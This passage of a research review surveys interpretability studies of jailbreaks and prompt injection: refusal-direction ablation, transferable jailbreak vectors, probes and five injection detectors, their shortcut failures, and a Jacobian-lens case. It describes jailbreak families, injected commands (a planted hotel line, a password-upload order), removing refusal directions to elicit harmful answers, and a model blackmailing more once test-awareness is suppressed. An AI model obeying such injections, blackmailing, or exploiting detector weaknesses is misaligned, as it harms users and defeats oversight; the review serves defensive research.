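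Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. But at that strength the model refuses almost everything, so differences between the directions would be hard to see. The wording of the refusals did differ. A direction derived from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, and one derived from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

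Removing directions revealed larger differences. The table gives the share of refused prompts that the models stopped refusing, on a test pool covering all the categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a single category (range) | 0.9% to 73.5% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 0% to 14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction probably works because averaging keeps what the categories share and cancels much of what is specific to each. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder and found a small core of features common to many categories and a longer list specific to a few. A model can therefore have many refusal directions that share a component, and the same might be true of jailbreak directions.

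### One vector against many jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 25 types of jailbreak and found that their activations cluster by type. That much would follow from differences in wording alone. The more interesting test used jailbreak vectors. For each type j, the vector is the average change in activation when the jailbreak is added to a harmful request:

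v(j) = average of [h(request with jailbreak j) − h(request alone)].

The researchers tested 12 to 14 jailbreak types per model, subtracting one type's vector while the model responded to requests that used another type. A vector from one type stopped most attacks of most other types, including types with very different meanings. When they subtracted a random vector instead, 57% to 71% of the attacks still worked.

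Adding a random vector stopped 29% to 43% of the attacks. Suppose a role-play vector stops 85% of encoded attacks and a random vector stops 40%. Only the 45-point difference is evidence that role-play and encoded attacks share something.

The vectors may also share a general effect of wrapping a request in other text, rather than a mechanism for jailbreaking. Each one comes from comparing a wrapped request with the same request on its own, so subtracting it may make any wrapped request look more like a bare one, which the model refuses. A stricter control would use a vector from wrappers that never succeed. If that vector stopped attacks just as well, the transfer would be weak evidence about how jailbreaks work.

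Ball and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks work in the same way, by weakening the model's perception of harm. The DAN result in *HARC* doesn't fit this, because the harmfulness signal stayed active during those attacks. The studies may be measuring different things. A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests can reflect refusal as well as harm, so an apparent drop in perceived harm could partly be a weaker refusal signal.

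### Probes that fail on a new attack

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They combined 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods to make a set of 10,800 attempts on five models. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether each attempt would succeed. When the training and test sets contained the same methods, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

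The researchers next took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of the probes' training data in turn. On the omitted method, the probes' average accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Linear probes and small neural networks both failed this test. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they accept that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

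Ministral 8B was an exception, with consistently better transfer. The researchers note that it had no explicit safety training, but far more attacks also succeeded on it, which gave more examples to learn from. The median success rate across methods was 26% on Ministral and 2% on Llama 3.2 3B. The best method on Llama succeeded 14% of the time, or on about 42 of 300 requests. A balanced test with 42 successes and 42 failures has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy, and the other methods had fewer successes. A shortage of examples may therefore explain some of the failure to transfer.

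Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change the model's activations. Shifting activations towards what one probe, a small neural network, classified as a successful jailbreak nearly doubled the attack success rate, and shifting them the other way lowered it. The features the probe detects can therefore influence behaviour. As with any such intervention, the model may have complied through a mechanism that the original jailbreaks do not use.

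### How both results can hold

A vector can transfer between two families of jailbreak even when a probe does not, because the probe has to separate successful attacks from failed ones, while the vector only has to shift the model enough that it no longer complies with an attack that would otherwise succeed.

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers. The first measures the push towards compliance, and the model complies when this number exceeds 2. The second reflects the style of the attack and has no effect on the reply. A harmful request with no attack added is at (0, 0).

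| Attack | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | (3, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Encoding | (3, 0) | (1, 4) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the role-play attacks uses the direction (2, 4), with a threshold of 2 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 16. The encoding attack that succeeded scores 6, and the one that failed scores 18. The probe gets both wrong because style separated successful role-play attacks from failed ones well, but means something different in the encoding attacks.

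The role-play vector is the average of (3, 5) and (1, 1), which is (2, 3). Subtracting it from the successful encoding attack gives (1, −3). The first number is now below 2, so the model refuses. The vector therefore transfers to the encoding attack, even though the probe failed completely.

In a real model, the shared number could be a component near the output, such as the strength of a refusal signal, while the features specific to each family come from earlier processing. The patch that carried over from direct to disguised injections is consistent with this. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is too. It studied seven jailbreak methods on five models and found that successful prompts strengthened components that favour agreeing words and weakened those that favour refusing ones. The components that mattered were mostly in the deeper layers.

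However, that last finding is close to what any successful jailbreak must produce. He et al. chose the components by how strongly they promote words of agreement or refusal. Whatever led the model to agree, a reply that begins by agreeing needs stronger promotion of agreement words and weaker promotion of refusal words, so a component shared across jailbreaks may reflect only the fact that the model agreed.

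The results for DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack are harder to reconcile with the idea that the families merge into one refusal signal near the output. If they did, that signal should have been weak in all three by layer 27, but it was weak in DAN and CodeAttack and active in PAIR. The shared component might appear only in the last few layers, or it might be a different direction from the one Chua and colleagues measured.

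### Tracing the routes

An attribution graph maps how features inside a model influence one another on a particular prompt. If different jailbreaks produce the same result through different internal mechanisms, these graphs should show it. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) built them for Llama-2-7B in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They replaced the output of each MLP with a set of 4,096 simpler features plus an error term, and weighted each link according to how strongly one feature affects the next.

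The strength of a path is the product of its weights. If a path has weights of 0.5 and 0.4 on a harmless prompt, its strength is 0.2. If the second weight falls to 0.1 during an attack, the strength falls to 0.05, a change of 75%. The researchers measured rerouting by averaging such changes over the 20 strongest paths.

Four of the 30 attacks in their main experiment succeeded. Success correlated with rerouting (r = 0.46, p = 0.01), but not with the number of suppressed features or the number of new ones. The researchers then removed the three strongest new features from each successful attack, and the model still did not refuse in any of the four cases. They conclude that attacks act through distributed paths.

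The evidence for this is thin because it rests on only four successes. The harmless prompts differed from the attacks in topic as well as technique. In one pair, the harmless prompt was a question about photosynthesis, while the attack told the model to ignore its training but asked for nothing harmful. At least two of the successful attacks led the model from a safe topic to a dangerous one, so rerouting may just measure how far a prompt moves between topics. One reply was counted as a success even though it began with the model describing itself as responsible and ethical.

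The failed removals are not evidence against a shared ending, because the researchers removed features the attack had introduced and did not restore a refusal signal. They might have removed the wrong features or too few, since one attack introduced 12 features. A better comparison would use the same harmful request in several jailbreaks, include both successes and failures for each, and trace where the paths join.

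### Results that would count against a shared ending

If jailbreak families work through separate mechanisms in early layers and a shared one in late layers, jailbreak vectors from early layers should transfer poorly between families, and vectors from late layers should transfer well. If early vectors transferred just as well, the families would already share a mechanism in the early layers. Late-layer probes should also be better than early-layer probes at predicting whether attacks from a new family succeed. Kirch and colleagues' main probes averaged the activations over all layers, which could hide such a difference. A fair test would need about the same number of successful attacks from every family.

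The most direct test would restore only the refusal signal. If c is the strength of that signal for the bare request, the researcher would change each successful attack's activation at a late layer to

x′ = x + (c − r̂·x)r̂.

This sets the signal to c and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If persona, rewriting and code attacks all failed after this edit, and random edits of the same size had much less effect, the three types of attack would share a point at which the model can be made to refuse. If the edit stopped persona attacks but not code attacks, they would not share such a point, at least for this direction. PAIR attacks are the most likely to still work after the edit, since their refusal signal is already active.

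A researcher could also remove the refusal direction from a jailbreak vector and subtract the remainder from the model's activations. If this still stopped jailbreaks from other families, the families would share something other than the refusal direction. Testing the remainder at several layers would then help to locate what they share.

None of these tests would show that the original jailbreaks worked by lowering the refusal signal, because a strong refusal signal might override an attack that had worked in some other way. The researcher would therefore also lower the signal on a request without a jailbreak, by as much as each jailbreak lowers it. If the model still refused, the jailbreak must have changed something else too.

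### Is resisting an injection a kind of refusal?

A prompt injection may ask for something that the model would never refuse. The hotel line, for example, contains nothing harmful to detect. If the assistant ignores it, the reason must be where the line came from or its irrelevance to the summary. Ignoring the line may still involve the same late-stage computation as a refusal, but it doesn't have to.

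Other injections ask for harmful acts, such as uploading a file of passwords, which an agent might refuse no matter who asked. Attack success rates on such commands therefore reflect both resistance to injections and ordinary refusal. Forged reasoning worked against models in both jailbreak and injection tests, but this doesn't settle whether the two defences are the same. A forged conclusion that an action is allowed could overcome a refusal based on harm or one based on who gave the order.

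An agent can also resist an injected command without explicitly refusing it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an Anthropic Haiku model called an audit tool and received an injected command to raise a user's permissions. The model reported that the audit was complete and never mentioned the command. In other cases, an agent may explicitly decline the command in its reasoning, but the study's measure, which counts steps, could not distinguish the two responses.

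No one seems to have published a measurement of how far a model uses the same internal machinery to resist an injection and to refuse a harmful request. The late patch experiment on Qwen3-4B comes fairly close, but it was designed so that resisting an attack meant refusing.

A result from Arditi and colleagues suggests that models can avoid giving a harmful answer without the usual refusal direction. They tested models whose weights could no longer write that direction, with and without each model's default system prompt.

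| Edited model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's system prompt contains safety guidelines, while Qwen's contains very little. The edited Llama models may have been following the guidelines as they would any other instruction. Following instructions in this way could also keep a model on its operator's task when an injected instruction conflicts with it. But further tests suggested that the content of the prompts did not fully explain the difference between the two families. The system prompt may also have produced refusals along a second direction that the edit left in place.

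Researchers could measure the overlap by removing the refusal direction from an agent that resists injections. On separate runs, they would put the hotel line or an order to upload passwords in the trail page. The agent would have to resist both commands before the removal. As a positive control, the removal should make the agent answer harmful requests from a user.

| What resistance depends on | Hotel line after removal | Password command after removal |
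|---|---|---|
| The refusal direction in every case | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| The refusal direction only when the command is harmful | Ignored | Obeyed |
| Something else | Ignored | Ignored |

The researchers should also put each command in real user tags, to check that the agent can carry it out. They would need to repeat the test with random directions, and with a mixed direction like the one Joad and colleagues built, since removing a single direction may leave other forms of refusal intact. Adding the refusal direction would be less informative, because the assistant would probably refuse to summarise the page at all, and the Alder would disappear whether or not resistance to injections normally depends on refusal.

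## Five internal signals compared on the same injections

Researchers have mostly tested internal signals of an injection on different models and attacks, so the published scores are hard to compare. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work at the security vendor Operant AI, scored five signals on the same inputs. They gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs each. Every prompt contained a trusted task followed by external content, such as an email or a support ticket. They used language models to judge whether each reply followed the injected instructions, and counted 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

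The five methods read different parts of the computation:

- PIShield is a linear probe on the last prompt token's activation, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- Attention Tracker measures how much certain heads shift their attention from the trusted task to the external content.
- The role probe measures how closely the external content's activations resemble those of system messages.
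- The exposure probe, from Dong and colleagues, reads the activation just before an agent replies to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection.
- The Jacobian lens converts an activation into a list of words that it makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

### Noticing an attack and being moved by it

On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker had almost the same overall AUROC, 0.793 and 0.794. Gupta and Tembey then compared the successful attacks with the harmless inputs, and separately compared the failed attacks with the same harmless inputs.

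| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of attacks in each group. For Attention Tracker on Qwen, it is 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691 = 0.794. If only 10% of the attacks had succeeded, the same detectors would have had overall scores of 0.717 for Attention Tracker and 0.872 for PIShield. A single score can therefore hide large differences in how well a method detects successful attacks.

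Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious attack produces a strong sign of injection but is easy for the model to reject. A subtler attack, such as a note in a support ticket asking for internal addresses, may look less like an attack but influence the reply more. If so, PIShield would score highest on attacks that fail. Attention Tracker measures something closer to whether the model carries information from a command into its reply, which it has to do to follow the command.

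This is compatible with the earlier finding that Attention Tracker flags attacks even when they fail, because a failed attack can score above the threshold and still score lower than a successful one. The two attention probes that Qin and colleagues trained show the difference between detecting an attack and predicting its success. According to Gupta and Tembey, the probe trained to detect the presence of an injection did so perfectly but predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, while the probe trained on success reached 0.953.

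The explanation is still tentative because the successful and failed groups contain different attacks, which may also differ in length, source and wording. Gupta and Tembey also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, all of which added a statement that the embedded instruction was authoritative. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so a signal that responded to the added statement would appear to track success there. They make up only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen, where the same pattern appears, so the added statement can't fully explain the pattern.

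A better test would keep the injected text fixed and vary the trusted task until the model followed the injection under only some tasks. If attention to the hotel line was higher whenever the Alder appeared in the summary, the wording of the line could not explain the difference. Changing the task could still affect attention for other reasons, so the researcher would also need to measure attention to a harmless line under the same tasks.

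### What adapting the methods cost

None of the five detectors was trained on the success labels, so the split by outcome is not simply a result of their training. But Gupta and Tembey had to change most of the methods to fit the shared prompts, so the table is not a ranking of the original detectors.

PIShield normally receives the external data separately, but here it received one combined prompt. Attention Tracker's score was attention to the trusted task divided by total attention to the task and the external content, instead of the raw attention to the task. The exposure probe was trained on long agent runs in AgentDojo but tested on single prompts, so its low overall AUROC on Gemma, 0.683, may reflect the change of setting more than a weak signal in the model.

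The role probe changed more. Ye and colleagues had measured Userness in text from tools. In the new test, the external content was part of a user message, where high Userness would have been correct, so Gupta and Tembey measured Systemness instead. In gpt-oss-20b, Systemness depends strongly on how early a token comes. If the models in the new test behave similarly, differences in text length or position could affect the score.

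Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on readings from the Jacobian lens, which is not itself a detector. Some of the readings came from the first 20 tokens of the reply, so if a model began by warning about an injection, the lens could pick up the warning. That may partly explain why this method did better on failed attacks. Because it uses tokens from the reply, the method also can't always block an attack before the model starts to reply.

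### Acting despite the signal

Dong and colleagues use the term "knowledge–action gap" for the difference between registering an injection and resisting it. They read Qwen3-8B's written reasoning in 634 turns where the agent had just received an injection and their probe had flagged it. Gupta and Tembey report that in 47.0% of these turns the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning did not mention the risk.

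In the first failure, the model wrote down the warning but did not act on it. In the second, a probe could read information that the model never included in its written reasoning. When the reasoning did contain an effective defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time.

Probes on Qwen3-8B also detected exposure better than success, with AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure and 0.825 to 0.891 for success. Some of this gap is unavoidable because Dong and colleagues generated the model's responses with some randomness, so the same prompt and activations could lead to success in one run and failure in another.

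"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the exposure probe measures. Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on transcripts that other models had produced, and Qwen3-8B's probe detected the injections about as well as those models' own probes did. The signal therefore seems to depend mainly on the transcript's text, and any capable model that reads it may produce the same signal.

To find out what the probes respond to, Dong and colleagues wrote 128 statements about what might be happening, such as "prompt-injection risk is present". They began the model's reasoning with a two-option question about each statement and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. They then scored each statement by

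B = √(αγ).

Here α is the strength of the rank correlation between the model's answers and the probe's scores. γ measures how well the answers predict an injection, using AUROC rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1.

In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring statement was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. The answers had an AUROC of 0.947, so γ was 0.894, and B was 0.613. That implies a correlation of only about 0.42, so the probe must also respond to other things. The statement that injection risk was present did not score highest in any of the eight models.

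In the three models that attacks fooled least often, the top statements were about injected text influencing the model's own planned response. Dong and colleagues suggest that linking the signal to planning helps a model resist attacks. This is a hypothesis, since they compared only eight models, which also differ in size and training. On Qwen3.5-27B, a reminder after every tool result cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 0.1%, so at least that model can resist most of these attacks when reminded to look for them.

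### Silent recognition through the Jacobian lens

A model may also recognise an injection without mentioning it anywhere. Researchers at Anthropic described such a case when they introduced the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each number in the final layer changes when a researcher slightly changes each number in an earlier layer. For each layer ℓ, they average these matrices over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of a token and a later position:

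J₍ℓ₎ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h₍ℓ₎(t), with t′ ≥ t.

They then score every word in the vocabulary for an activation h₍ℓ₎:

scores = softmax(W norm(J₍ℓ₎h₍ℓ₎)),

where W contains the model's own output embeddings and norm rescales the vector. Averaging over many texts keeps what an activation generally makes the model likely to say and removes much of what is specific to one context.

Suppose an activation is (1, 4), and in the final layer the first number raises the score of the word "fake" and the second raises the score of "trail". Reading the activation directly would give "trail". If the layers in between swap the two numbers on average, J turns the activation into (4, 1), and the lens gives "fake".

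In the reported case, an auditing program let Claude Opus 4.5 choose what to search for, then returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Claude ignored the results in its reply and described made-up research progress. At a position inside the results, the lens gave "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". When the user asked whether Claude had seen the results, the lens's top words included "honest" and "disclosure".

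Gurnee and colleagues say that Claude left the results out because it recognised the injection, but they do not report an intervention in this case. They did intervene in another test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive. When they removed the lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model wrote that the scenario was a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and its blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Removing the directions for "fake" and "injection" while Opus 4.5 read the search results would show whether its silent recognition of the injection had a similar effect.

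The case is also an unusual injection, since Gurnee and colleagues describe the results as containing false claims rather than a command, and it is a narrow basis for a detector. Gupta and Tembey's classifier tracked the same six words most closely, though they also added a longer list of related concepts. Qwen and Gemma may represent a suspicious command with other words, which could help explain why the classifier was close to chance on successful attacks against Gemma.

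An empty lens reading is weak evidence that a model did not detect an injection. The standard lens covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) adds that the lens favours words the model will soon output, and that averaging over all positions introduces noise from unimportant ones.

### High scores without reading the injection

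A detector can score well by using features that happen to accompany injections. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, using 80 recorded web tasks. When the attack was a banner on a screenshot, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers also replaced the banner's message with gibberish of the same length, in the same place and style. The probe had apparently learned to detect a banner with writing on it, because it easily distinguished the real banners from a plain coloured box (0.990) but could not distinguish them from the gibberish (0.489).

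With attacks in text, four numbers about the step and the prompt's length gave a perfect score, while the probe reached 0.705 and 0.771. The perfect score was built into the test, because one of the numbers was the change in length from the clean version, which is always zero for clean prompts. In a more informative comparison, with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probe ranked the harmless text above the attack in 70% of tasks for one type of text and 85% for the other. The test set had only 20 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

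Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, applied similar checks to the exposure probe's training method on six text models. In the usual data, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked runs, where injections arrive at predictable points and make tool results longer. A classifier using only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from the model, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

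They then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in a run without the injection. The standard probe's AUROC fell from about 0.99 to 0.87, still well above the chance level of 0.5, so it detected something about the injection. But it also raised many false alarms. Adding clean twins and harmless text formatted like the attack to the training data removed most of them. The table gives the median share of each input that the probes flagged, in applications included in their training data.

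| Input | Standard training | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% |

In new applications, the improved probe flagged only 6% of clean twins, but it caught fewer of the attacks without special formatting, 58% compared with 95%.

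Dong and colleagues responded to the earlier warning by testing on new attacks, tasks and agent instructions. As they added training data, the gap between training and test scores narrowed, which they took as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. But a shortcut that works in both sets of data doesn't create a gap. If injections make tool results longer everywhere in AgentDojo, testing on new AgentDojo tasks won't reveal that a probe is responding to length.

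Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple classifier on only the words of the latest tool result. With the matched examples, it distinguished AgentDojo's attacks from their twins at least as well as the probe did. A probe's score on such a test is therefore little evidence about how the model processes an injection.

Careful controls can rule out particular shortcuts. Yu and colleagues trained their role probes on data where quotation marks tended to go with one role, and tested them on data where the marks went with the other. The probes still had AUROCs of 0.924 on Qwen and 0.918 on Llama, while a classifier using length, position and punctuation was close to chance, so punctuation doesn't explain the result. But the prompts asking the model to carry out a command were worded differently from those asking it to summarise a note, so the probes could have relied on that wording.

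### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts that included jailbreaks, injections and harmless text. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron, so a probe could learn that ordinary business emails are safe.

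The usual test puts different prompts from the same datasets in the training and test sets, which rewards this shortcut. Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, it fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. On the Enron emails, accuracy was 99.2% when the training data included other Enron emails and 82.6% when it did not.

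A separate classifier identified the source of a prompt 96.6% of the time from features of Llama's activations, so dataset identity was available to the probes. But Fomin does not claim that shortcuts caused the fall. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Removing the directions that best identified the datasets slightly reduced accuracy on left-out data, so those directions also seem to contain information about attacks.

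A held-out dataset can contain new kinds of attack as well as a new style, and the test cannot separate their effects. A researcher could separate them by rewriting the same attacks in the style of several datasets. A probe that failed only when the style was new would have learned the style, while one that also failed on new attacks in a familiar style would lack a general signal for attacks.

### What this means for earlier detectors

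TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2025, compares a model's activations before and after it reads external text:

d = h(task and external text) − h(task).

Kale and Vishwanath note that this subtraction holds the conversation fixed, which helps protect TaskTracker from the position shortcut. But d still reflects the length and style of the external text. Fomin says TaskTracker's tests held out types of attack but drew the training and test data from the same underlying datasets. Its published scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on text from a new source. Fomin's own probe doesn't use the subtraction, so its fall from 0.996 to 0.912 doesn't estimate how much TaskTracker's score would fall.

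InstructDetector, from 2025, combines activations with gradients to find instructions inside external content. Such a detector needs to be tested on harmless instructions too, because ordinary pages and emails contain many of them. On the trail page, for example, a useful detector would have to flag the hotel line but not the sentence asking walkers to close a gate. Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe still flagged a third of the harmless instructions addressed to people. They did not test InstructDetector, so its rate could be higher or lower.
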